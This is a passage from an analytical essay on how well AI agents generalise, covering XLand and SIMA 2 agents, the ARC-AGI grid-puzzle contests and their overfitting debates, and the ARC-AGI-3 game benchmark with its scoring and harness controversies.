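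Agents training on the smaller pool of 200 million tasks would seldom have met the same task twice. Each agent trained for 25 billion steps and spent 30 episodes, of at least 75 steps each, on every task it accepted, so it can have practised at most about 11 million tasks, and one million is more likely. But in a million tasks from this pool, an agent would have met each world about 250 times and each game about 20 times on average, compared with about 20 and 2 times in the larger pool. The agents probably overfitted to worlds and games that kept returning in new combinations, so the number of distinct worlds and games may matter more than the number of tasks.

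Another experiment kept the number of tasks roughly the same but replaced the 4,000 worlds with a single empty room, in which objects started in 5,000 different arrangements. In the empty room, performance began to fall once the network grew past a certain size, whereas larger networks kept improving with the varied worlds. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of agents began by imitating different teachers, which could account for part of the difference.

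### Overfitting to the generator

The held-out games in both studies came from the same grammar as the training games. Stooke and colleagues excluded test games that matched a training game, even after swapping colours, but every goal used the same four relations and nine objects. The agent had never played hide and seek, but it had trained on goals that involved seeing the other player. Like the robot that obeyed new combinations of familiar words, it was mostly recombining things it had practised.

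Let P be the distribution of tasks that the generator produces, and let Q again be the distribution of all the tasks that matter. The gap then has two parts:

gap = (training score − average score under P) + (average score under P − average score under Q)

Generating more tasks shrinks the first part, and testing on held-out games from the generator measures only that part. The second part can stay large no matter how many games the generator produces. An agent has overfitted to the generator when it does worse under Q because it relies on regularities that hold throughout P.

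In the gap tasks, for example, the researchers put a chasm between the agent and its target, and the agent fell in and was stuck for the rest of the game. XLand's generator never built a place that a player could not get out of, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that their agents assume they cannot be trapped. That assumption was correct in every training world, so training on more worlds from the same generator would not have corrected it.

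AdA had a similar weakness. In a task called Spacer Tool, two objects must come together, but they are destroyed if the player lifts or touches them, so the player has to push them with a third object. People could do this, but AdA failed even after it was shown a successful human demonstration, a method that had helped it with some other tasks. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA's training method could have made them even rarer. If AdA always fails a task and predicts that it will fail, its prediction error is close to zero and the task never enters the archive.

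A third result is harder to interpret. Two tasks used the same landscape, with a yellow cube down the right-hand path and a black cube down the left. AdA did worse when it had to find the yellow cube. It may have preferred black cubes or left turns, although the generator had no evident bias toward either. Swapping the cubes would show which preference it was.

These cases are suggestive, but a hand-written task can be harder than a generated one for other reasons. A stronger test would use pairs of tasks that differ only in something the generator never produces, such as the same jump over a shallow ditch and over a deep one. People would also play both versions to show how much harder the change makes the task. Researchers could also leave a whole relation, such as "hold", out of training and measure how many attempts the agent needs to learn it. Another team could write its own generator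 to test the agent, without seeing the first. If the agent's score fell much further than people's, the agent would have overfitted to its generator.

### Worlds from other designers

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, broadened the grammar for generating tasks. Their generator assembles two-dimensional physics problems, and can represent walking robots, grasping, simple video games and many standard reinforcement learning exercises. They trained one agent on tens of millions of these problems, then let it practise particular tasks. It did much better than agents that learned those tasks from scratch, and solved some that ordinary training could not. As with XLand's 30 minutes of extra training, this shows that broad practice makes later learning easier. But the particular tasks it practised use the same two-dimensional physics, so the result can't show how much would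 carry over to a different kind of world.

Commercial video games are not limited to the designers' grammar, because other people made them for other purposes. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) trained an agent on seven such games and three research environments. The agent is based on Google's language model Gemini and learned mostly from recordings of people following instructions. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a human player would.

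The team held out entire games and measured the agent's performance in two of them:

- **ASKA**, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, has unfamiliar graphics, menus and rules. The team chose it partly because it was so recent that Gemini was unlikely to know much about it. However, the skills it needs, such as gathering, crafting, building and fighting, also appear in the training games. One of those, Valheim, is a Viking survival game too.
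- **Minecraft** supplied 50 tasks, each with 15 different starting conditions. The agent had not trained on the game, but Gemini had learned a great deal about it from the internet. The team treats this as a test of whether the agent can turn that knowledge into action.

The SIMA Team reports that the agent comes much closer to human performance than its predecessor, SIMA 1, and generalises robustly to unseen environments. A success in ASKA is better evidence of generality than a success in another XLand game because the agent's developers did not design ASKA, although its genre is still familiar. The team also tried the agent in The Gunk, a story-based game unlike the others, and in photorealistic worlds that a model called Genie 3 generates from a description or a picture. These would test the agent's range more strictly, but the team assessed them only by watching what the agent did, which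 can't show how large the remaining gap is.

SIMA 2 can also keep learning in a new world without a person setting its tasks. One model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts, which then serve as training data. This is closer to what the founders of developmental AI wanted than practice on tasks from a fixed grammar, but it makes the agent depend on the scoring model. If that model scores standing beside a tree as chopping it down, the agent will learn to stand beside trees, and held-out tasks won't reveal the error, just as they didn't reveal the fault in the pushing robot's camera program.

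## ARC grid puzzles: hidden tasks under years of competition

All of XLand's games came from one generator, so an agent could learn to rely on whatever the generator did every time. François Chollet had tried to prevent this in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. People wrote its grid puzzles by hand, each around a different rule. Chollet published it in 2019 with the paper that defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, and kept some of the puzzles secret. Since 2020, contestants have tried to solve these secret puzzles or the harder ones that replaced them.

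### A rule from a few examples

A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and then a test input without its output. The solver must work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to the test input. Grids can have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

In one of the simplest puzzles, each input grid has three rows of three cells, with one grey cell in each row. In the output, a single colour fills each row, depending on whether its grey cell was on the left, in the middle or on the right. Only 27 such inputs exist, so a lookup table could hold every answer, but it would be useless for the next puzzle, which has a different rule.

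*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) states that the puzzles assume only "Core Knowledge", which includes the idea of an object, basic topology and simple arithmetic with whole numbers. Children everywhere usually acquire this knowledge before the age of four. Because the puzzles need no language or facts about the world, a solver should gain little from knowing more than a small child. The report also states that it should be impossible to prepare for any of the tasks in advance, but the contests have seriously challenged that claim.

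### Public, semi-private and private tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up, has run the contests since 2024. Its second set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, has three parts:

- **Public:** 1,000 training tasks and 120 evaluation tasks. Anyone can study them and train on them.
- **Semi-private:** 120 tasks that determine the standings during a contest. The foundation also uses them to test commercial models over the internet, so some may have leaked.
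- **Private:** 120 tasks that decide the winners and never leave the organisers' control.

Entrants upload a program, which has twelve hours on four modest graphics processors to attempt all 240 hidden tasks. ARC Prize cuts off internet access during the run, and entrants must publish their code before they learn their private score. A team therefore can't use the private score to choose among its versions, but it can use the semi-private score. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports 189 scored runs on the semi-private tasks. Five runs of one system averaged 33.06 per cent, and the best scored 34.86. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so by the expected-maximum formula the best of five should beat the average by about 2.3 points through luck alone.

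### Search, then training during the test

The 2020 contest drew 913 teams. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks with a brute-force search over hand-written operations. Such operations might rotate or crop a grid, or recolour an object. The program tries chains of operations until one reproduces all the demonstration outputs, then applies that chain to the test input. With 100 operations, there are a million chains of three, so the search soon becomes too long for rules with many steps.

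The program found a new chain of operations for each secret puzzle, which a lookup table can't do. But its author chose those operations after studying the public puzzles, so much of the knowledge came from a person. Its success is evidence that the author guessed well what other ARC puzzles would need, and weaker evidence of the machine's ability to learn.

Search without a neural network has improved since then. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that scores 13.33 per cent on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of CPU time per task.

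Neural networks did very badly in 2020, when none scored above 1 per cent. They caught up in 2024 through test-time training, in which a network goes on learning during the test itself. In one version, it works like this:

1. Developers train a language model to write out grids as text.
2. The model receives a new puzzle with, say, three demonstrations. The program hides the output of one and trains the model to produce it from the other two, then repeats this with each of the others.
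3. It adds rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies of the demonstrations, to give the model more to learn from.
4. The retrained model proposes answers to the real test input. The program keeps those that the model still finds likely when the whole puzzle is turned or mirrored.

The ARChitects team used test-time training to reach 53.5 per cent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Test-time training is closer to skill acquisition than the 2020 method because it changes the network's weights using each puzzle's own examples. However, Nguyen and Trinh note that the best systems of 2024 and 2025 had also trained on generated puzzles beforehand. One generator produces unlimited new examples of the rules in the public training tasks. Under Chollet's definition, that practice counts as experience, so these systems learned less efficiently than three demonstrations per puzzle would suggest.

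### Millions of practice puzzles

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules often have several steps or depend on context. People need about 300 seconds for an average task, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1. Between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it.

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams. The winner, NVIDIA's NVARC team, solved 24.03 per cent of the private tasks with a system developed directly from the 2024 winner's. The new puzzles take people ten times as long, so difficulty could explain much of the fall from 53.5 to 24.03 per cent, though the fall may also reflect a generalisation gap.

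NVARC combined test-time training with artificial puzzles and trained its network on 3.26 million samples. NVIDIA explains that the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns", without searching for a complete program. Other entrants prepared in the same way. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system whose builders generated more than 2.3 million puzzles to train a small language model.

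This is targeted preparation on a huge scale, but what the network learned from it is less clear. Practice on millions of rules could teach a general way of finding rules, or just the kinds of rule that ARC's authors like. Nguyen and Trinh, whose experiments give a hint, built a generator with 12,000 rules that each behave differently, and rejected any puzzle that one of 12 simple shortcut programs could solve. They then continued training the NVARC model on various mixtures of tasks. Practice on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised its average semi-private score from 28.96 to 31.72. None of the versions that practised on artificial puzzles, including one that used all 95,993 from the new generator, beat the version that used only real tasks.

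The artificial puzzles looked unlike ARC's. The input and output had the same shape in 10 per cent of their pairs, against 70 per cent in the public evaluation tasks. If the network had lacked general practice at finding rules, 12,000 new rules should have helped. It seems to have benefited only from more puzzles in ARC's own style. This evidence is weak, because the gain was under three points and the network may already have had all the artificial practice it could use.

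### From 24 to 91 per cent

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25 per cent on the private tasks, and three other teams also passed 85 per cent. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives this as the score on the hidden tasks. With 120 tasks, the standard deviation of such a score due to chance is about 2.6 points, so luck can't account for a rise of 67 points in one year.

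*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22 per cent on the semi-private tasks with an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle separately. Each writes a program for the suspected rule and runs it on examples, and another copy then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. For the puzzle with grey cells, the program would need only a few lines of code to find the grey cell and fill the row.

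Like the 2020 winner, this system looks for a program that fits the demonstrations, but its model writes whatever operations the puzzle seems to need, while the 2020 program could only combine operations from a fixed list. Solving a puzzle this way is much better evidence of skill acquisition, provided the model had not already been trained on similar rules.

The model alone does not explain the score, because Nguyen and Trinh reached 56.67 per cent with the same model, the same kind of hardware and a tool for checking programs. Frieder attributes the high score to a combination of many design and training choices. Chollet and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2025, when added software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. In January 2026 they judged that engineering was the main obstacle to higher accuracy in this format,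 but that matching human efficiency would take new ideas.

Scores have also risen for commercial models, which aren't bound by the contest's hardware limits. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5 and 93.8 per cent. Companies built these models for general use, so high scores are no longer confined to systems designed for the puzzles. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the models were trained on ARC-style puzzles.

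### Learning the format while the answers stay secret

Chollet and colleagues concluded that such practice was already affecting the scores. A private test set stops a model from memorising the answers, but it gives less protection when the private tasks closely resemble the public ones, because a model that has seen enough public material can adapt what it knows. They call this "knowledge overfitting" and assert that it is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether anyone intended it.

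*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could deliberately overfit a model to ARC. The model invents new puzzles in the ARC format, solves them and checks the solutions. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, then repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the model has practiced so many of the likely ARC rules that it has little left to work out during the test.

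This is overfitting to a format. The system can solve new tasks of the familiar kind, but its score overstates how well it would find rules presented in some other way. The private tasks come from the same organisation and follow the same conventions as the public ones, so they measure only the first part of the two-part gap from XLand. Under Kapoor and colleagues' rule, a claim about general intelligence would require holding out whole domains, but ARC holds out individual puzzles.

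The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Programs that test language models usually present ARC grids as rows of digits, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. Its training data evidently included enough ARC puzzles for it to recognise them from the digits alone.

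That shows the model was exposed to puzzles the foundation publishes for people to train on, which is unsurprising. It does not show how many private tasks the model would have failed without that exposure, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect. An experimenter could estimate it by keeping the puzzles' rules but changing how the puzzles look, for example by replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols or the squares with hexagons. As with the paired tasks suggested for XLand, people would also have to take both versions, since the new one might simply be harder to read.

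### Five other uses for a rule

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) keeps ARC's format but requires more than the output grid. The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", Mancoridis and colleagues' term for answering a test question correctly but failing closely related ones. As with the Bayley items for toddlers, a right answer is better evidence of understanding in a person than in a machine, because a machine may misunderstand in ways that people don't.

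For each puzzle, the model sees the usual demonstrations and must use the rule in five ways, each in a fresh conversation:

- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule. It has to work on hundreds of further examples.
- **Classification:** judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule. All five judgements must be right.
- **Generation:** invent a new pair that follows the rule.
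- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule, without replacing most of it.
- **Inversion:** given an output, find an input that would produce it.

In the grey-cell puzzle, inversion means looking at three coloured rows and putting a grey cell in the right place in each. Someone who understood the rule would find all five easy, except perhaps writing the program.

Answers are scored automatically, using two programs for each puzzle: one generates fresh examples, and the other computes the correct output for any input. Beger and colleagues tested five models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, which no model could have seen. The table shows the percentage of puzzles for which each model produced the right output grid and the percentage for which it passed all five other tests.

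| Model | Public tasks, right grid | Public tasks, all five uses | New tasks, right grid | New tasks, all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

Gemini and Claude score almost the same on output grids for the public tasks, but differ by 20 points on the five uses. Kimi ranks last on the ordinary measure but has nearly twice MiniMax's score on the five uses. The ordinary measure doesn't capture real differences between models.

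Part of the drop from the first column to the second is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five unrelated tests 85 per cent of the time will pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. Every model did better than the figure calculated this way from its separate scores, because a puzzle that is easy in one way tends to be easy in the others.

Beger and colleagues therefore looked for contradictions. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its program agreed with its wrong answer in only 21.1 per cent of cases. This is not very surprising, since a correct program ought to disagree with a wrong answer. It is more useful to calculate from their counts how often models failed to apply a rule they had stated correctly in code. Across the five models, those that had written a correct program still invented an invalid pair 16 per cent of the time and failed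 at inversion 10 per cent of the time.

Some of this is ordinary inconsistency. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. For 20 puzzles that it had passed, the researchers found a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials when they tested all five uses once, and in 20.2 per cent when they tested a single use five times. Repetition alone would thus have revealed most of the failures, and testing different uses added about five percentage points.

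The new puzzles are more relevant to overfitting. Scores for producing the correct grid were 24 to 53 points lower on them than on the public tasks, which at least one of the models had reportedly trained on. Beger et al. estimate that the new puzzles are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, so a generalisation gap can't explain the whole difference. They checked that their colleagues could solve the puzzles but did not measure how people do on the five uses.

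The researchers also ran the models at low reasoning settings. Claude's score on all five uses of the public tasks fell from 37.6 to 21.8 per cent when they removed its thinking allowance, so a larger allowance might raise the scores. The models date from early 2026, and those at the top of the foundation's list in November would probably do better.

### Two readings of the rise

One can read the rise from 20 to 91 per cent as progress in acquiring skills. The winning programs were tested offline on secret puzzles, so their scores count as developer-aware generalisation in Chollet's sense. The methods also became more adaptable, moving from a fixed list of operations to systems that train themselves or write new code for each puzzle. The foundation regards reasoning models as a real advance and points out that their progress on ARC came with progress in mathematics and programming.

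Results from CompressARC, a tiny network with 76,000 adjustable numbers, also support this reading. It starts each puzzle untrained, learns from that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and solves 20 per cent of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Learning from a few examples must therefore be enough for some puzzles. But CompressARC solves only 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, so this doesn't explain the recent scores.

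The other reading is that developers and models have become familiar with one kind of puzzle. The millions of artificial tasks, Gemini's knowledge of the colour code and the lower scores on P-ARC all fit this. So does a result from the 2026 contest. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard, which is above NVARC's winning score from the year before. A network that small with no other training presumably can't do much besides grid puzzles, so a system can reach a respectable score on ARC-AGI-2 with very little general competence.

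The two readings are compatible, and both are probably partly right. A system that solves nine in ten secret puzzles can infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples, at least in coloured grids. It is much less certain that the system has general competence, because no one has measured how much the ability depends on the grids. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* states that designers who want to test true generalisation must now make their private tasks different in kind from anything they publish. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page confirms that 2026 was the format's last year in an official contest.

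## ARC-AGI-3: games with no stated goal

In every ARC grid puzzle, the task is to produce a missing output grid, so developers always knew what to train for. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a successor, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing.

### Learning the rules by playing

*ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's technical paper, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player should have learned earlier.

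*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called ls20, whose goal and rules a new player doesn't know. The player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching one kind of marker rotates the symbol, and touching another changes its colour. The player has limited energy and can refuel at certain stations, each of which works only once.

When a language model plays, the foundation turns each picture into text and adds a short prompt: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The prompt doesn't explain what winning involves, and the main sign of success is that the next level begins.

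Withholding the goal removes much of what developers of earlier systems could train for. Even in REAL and XLand, the agent received each goal at the start of the task. In a private ARC-AGI-3 game, neither the agent nor its developers know the goal, so the developers can't reward the agent for practising it. But they know the game will have a grid, a handful of actions and a series of levels, and they can prepare for those.

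The foundation set up a game studio to make the games. Its designers used only the Core Knowledge of the earlier puzzles and avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. Except in the introductory levels, random play was supposed to win a level less than once in 10,000 tries.

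Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for each public one. The hidden games are also harder than the public ones, and most work differently, which addresses the foundation's own complaint about the grid puzzles.

### Counting actions

The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number needed by people who are also new to the game. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the agent's count, then

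level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A level that the agent doesn't finish scores 0. The foundation averages the level scores in each game, weighting each level by its number, and then averages the scores of all the games.

Take a game with three levels. An agent needs 20 actions on level 1, where people need 10, so it scores (10/20)² = 0.25. It matches people on level 2 and scores 1, then fails level 3. Its score for the game is

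(1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 2.25 / 6 = 37.5%

Without the square, an agent that took twice as many actions as people would still get half marks. The foundation also caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed. In this example the cap is 3/6, or 50 per cent, however few actions the agent took on the first two levels.

The score counts only the actions an agent takes in the game. An agent can reason for any length of time between moves, and practise before the test, without losing points. The score therefore measures one part of Chollet's definition of intelligence, how much experience a system needs within a new task, but not how much experience it had beforehand.

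To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because finishing that slowly would earn at most 4 per cent of the marks for that level. But the levels come in order, so the agent also can't play the later ones, which count most towards the score. An agent that was slow to understand a game but quick afterwards would therefore score almost nothing.

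### What people score

ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark with the claim that "Humans score 100%" while frontier AI scores 0.26 per cent. About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them finished it, so the human figure doesn't describe a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and 145 of them (42 per cent) were complete wins. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 12 finished sp80.

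The baseline for a level was originally the number of actions the second-best player took. In one level, players had to make an early choice before they had enough information to choose well, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution, so a strict baseline penalised bad luck. The foundation therefore switched to the median of the players who finished the level. Suppose five people finish in 10, 12, 24, 26 and 30 actions. An agent that needs 24 would have scored 25 per cent under the old rule and scores 100 per cent under the new one.

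The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100 overall. Together the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

Some baselines rest on very few people. When the number of finishers is even, the foundation uses the slower of the middle two. Only two people finished the last level of sp80, so the slower one sets its baseline. A system that "beats the human baseline" has beaten a middling finisher, which is harder than beating the average person but easier than beating the best.

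### Misread games

Models did very badly at first. The best at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games. In a trial contest the year before, a much simpler system had won with 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. That system learned to predict which actions would change the picture, much like the change predictor in REAL-X, and tried as many of those actions as it could to find a win by chance.

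For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize studied 160 recorded runs to find out why these two later models had also scored below 1 per cent. The foundation wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and had a person check the findings.

The most common failure was noticing an action's effect without understanding its purpose. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Within six steps, Opus 4.7 had found the action that turns the container and the one that pours the paint, but it never combined them into a plan.

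Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, and models likened other games to Tetris, Pong and CoinRun. They then used their actions to test the familiar game's rules.

In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while playing by a mistaken rule, that a click teleported its character. The level could be completed despite this mistake. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but the model kept applying the same rule and got no further. It had found a shortcut within a single game, and its early success seemed to confirm the rule.

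Replays can be interpreted in more than one way. In ar25, two objects move as mirror images of each other, and according to the analysis, Opus 4.7 understood this by its fourth step. But ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 took 136 actions to complete the same level and never stated the rule, while Opus 4.8 needed 24. The two accounts may describe different runs. The reasoning attributed to GPT-5.5 also came from a special mode that asked it to explain itself, because the official test did not return its reasoning.

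### Human design in the harness

The official test gave models no tools. Other researchers soon ran the same models in more elaborate harnesses, with files, code and instructions, and got far higher scores. The foundation kept these scores off its official leaderboard because a harness can raise a model's score by supplying its designer's solution.

An extreme case of overfitting is easy to build. The foundation released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public set by replaying recorded human games. Like the Brute in Atari, it would be useless in any game it had no recording of. The foundation calls this task-specific overfitting, and uses "domain-specific overfitting" for a system built or trained for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example on thousands of games that imitate them.

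The foundation also ran an experiment in which researchers it had hired built harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game tr87, but left it at 0 on bp35. The foundation concluded that such harnesses' performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

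That conclusion is too strong for this evidence, because tr87 wasn't one of the three practice games either. The harness had carried over to one new game and not to another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results on the public games, lists a score of 50.2 per cent from the same Duke researchers shortly before the launch. If this was the same harness, it averaged at least about 43 per cent on the other 22 games, even assuming a perfect score on the three practice games. Part of the design evidently worked for games its builders didn't know.

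By July several entries on that leaderboard stood at 99 or 100 per cent. The public games had been open to everyone for months, so we can't tell from these scores how much the builders had learned from the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the first announcement of the Schema harness, also reported selected scores. One model played every game, a second model replayed those with scores below 80, and the researchers kept the higher score for each game.

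In their later paper, Zeng and colleagues reached 99.2 per cent with one model, Claude Fable 5, which had scored 58.7 in an ordinary coding harness. Schema makes the model write its theory of the game as a program:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness runs the program on every move so far and reports any wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct it.
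3. The model searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that should win, at no cost in actions.
4. The harness carries out the sequence and stops at the first surprise.

They removed these parts one at a time, using Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the highest human action counts. The full harness scored 72.9 per cent. The score fell to 62.3 per cent without the check against past moves, 52.4 without the stop at the first surprise, and 58.8 when the model kept its theory in prose instead of code. These parts amount to a method of investigation that people supplied and the model applied, and none of them contains the answer to a particular game.

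A better check on such a harness is to test it on a different benchmark. Zeng and colleagues tried Schema on DiG-bench, a different team's set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it. At maximum effort, it won 21 with Schema and 19 without, so the harness mattered less when the model could think longer.

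### Memory between moves

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games in July. OpenAI complained that the official harness handicapped its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and its own brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn.

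The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A single picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most about 42 pictures, and many levels take more than that.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

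This casts some doubt on the earlier replay analysis. The foundation had criticised GPT-5.5 for switching between theories without committing to any, but a player that had forgotten why it made its last move might behave the same way. Forgetting fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model stuck with wrong theories.

François Chollet accepted much of the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, if testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies could be unequal because they offer different settings.

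That headline's claim doesn't follow from the scores. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists Anthropic's model at 30.2 per cent on the official leaderboard, which excludes the public games. OpenAI's 38.3 per cent came from the public games, which are easier. Sol had scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones under the official harness.

### From 8 to 100 per cent

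In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own system for retaining reasoning and compacting old material. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these percentages for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
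|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The 99.9 is the best of six results, but the lowest is 96.7, so choosing the best makes little difference. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and OpenAI's developers had not seen them, so a solution built into the harness by a designer can't explain the 37-point gain between the best scores in the two columns. Under the Standard harness, the model mainly lacked access to its own earlier thinking.

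An odd result in the table also suggests this. Under the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little private reasoning than with none. One possible reason is that a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. This is a guess, since ARC Prize doesn't explain the result.

The foundation still defends the Standard harness. It allows a fair comparison between companies, and the foundation expects a future general intelligence to manage under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. But the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions people played under in the baseline study, because they remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. The foundation now publishes both scores.

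Faisal reports the Standard scores that the foundation released in December and two of the adapter scores. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list of results. That list doesn't specify the harness, but its scores for the other two models match their adapter scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
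| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

With adapters, the three models all score too close to the maximum to tell them apart. Under the Standard harness, their scores are more than 30 points apart and their ranking changes.

Entrants to the foundation's contest had to work offline with open models. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent, but the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. The system that Frieder describes scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, with nine hours on one graphics processor. Its agents test their ideas in short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The test games don't change the model's weights. These results weaken the foundation's early claim that gains from a harness don't carry over to unseen games, but the systems were built for ARC-AGI-3 and their scores are weak evidence of how they would do on other tasks.

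The foundation still saw some value in harness research. In the spring it predicted that the best general ideas from external harnesses would move into the models themselves, as step-by-step reasoning had. In December it awarded the contest's first prize for papers to Alexis Fox and colleagues, from the team behind the Duke harness, for a method that lets a model use code to search its complete history.

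### What a near-perfect score supports

The result is strong evidence that the best models can now work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game of this kind. At maximum effort with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after learning to win.

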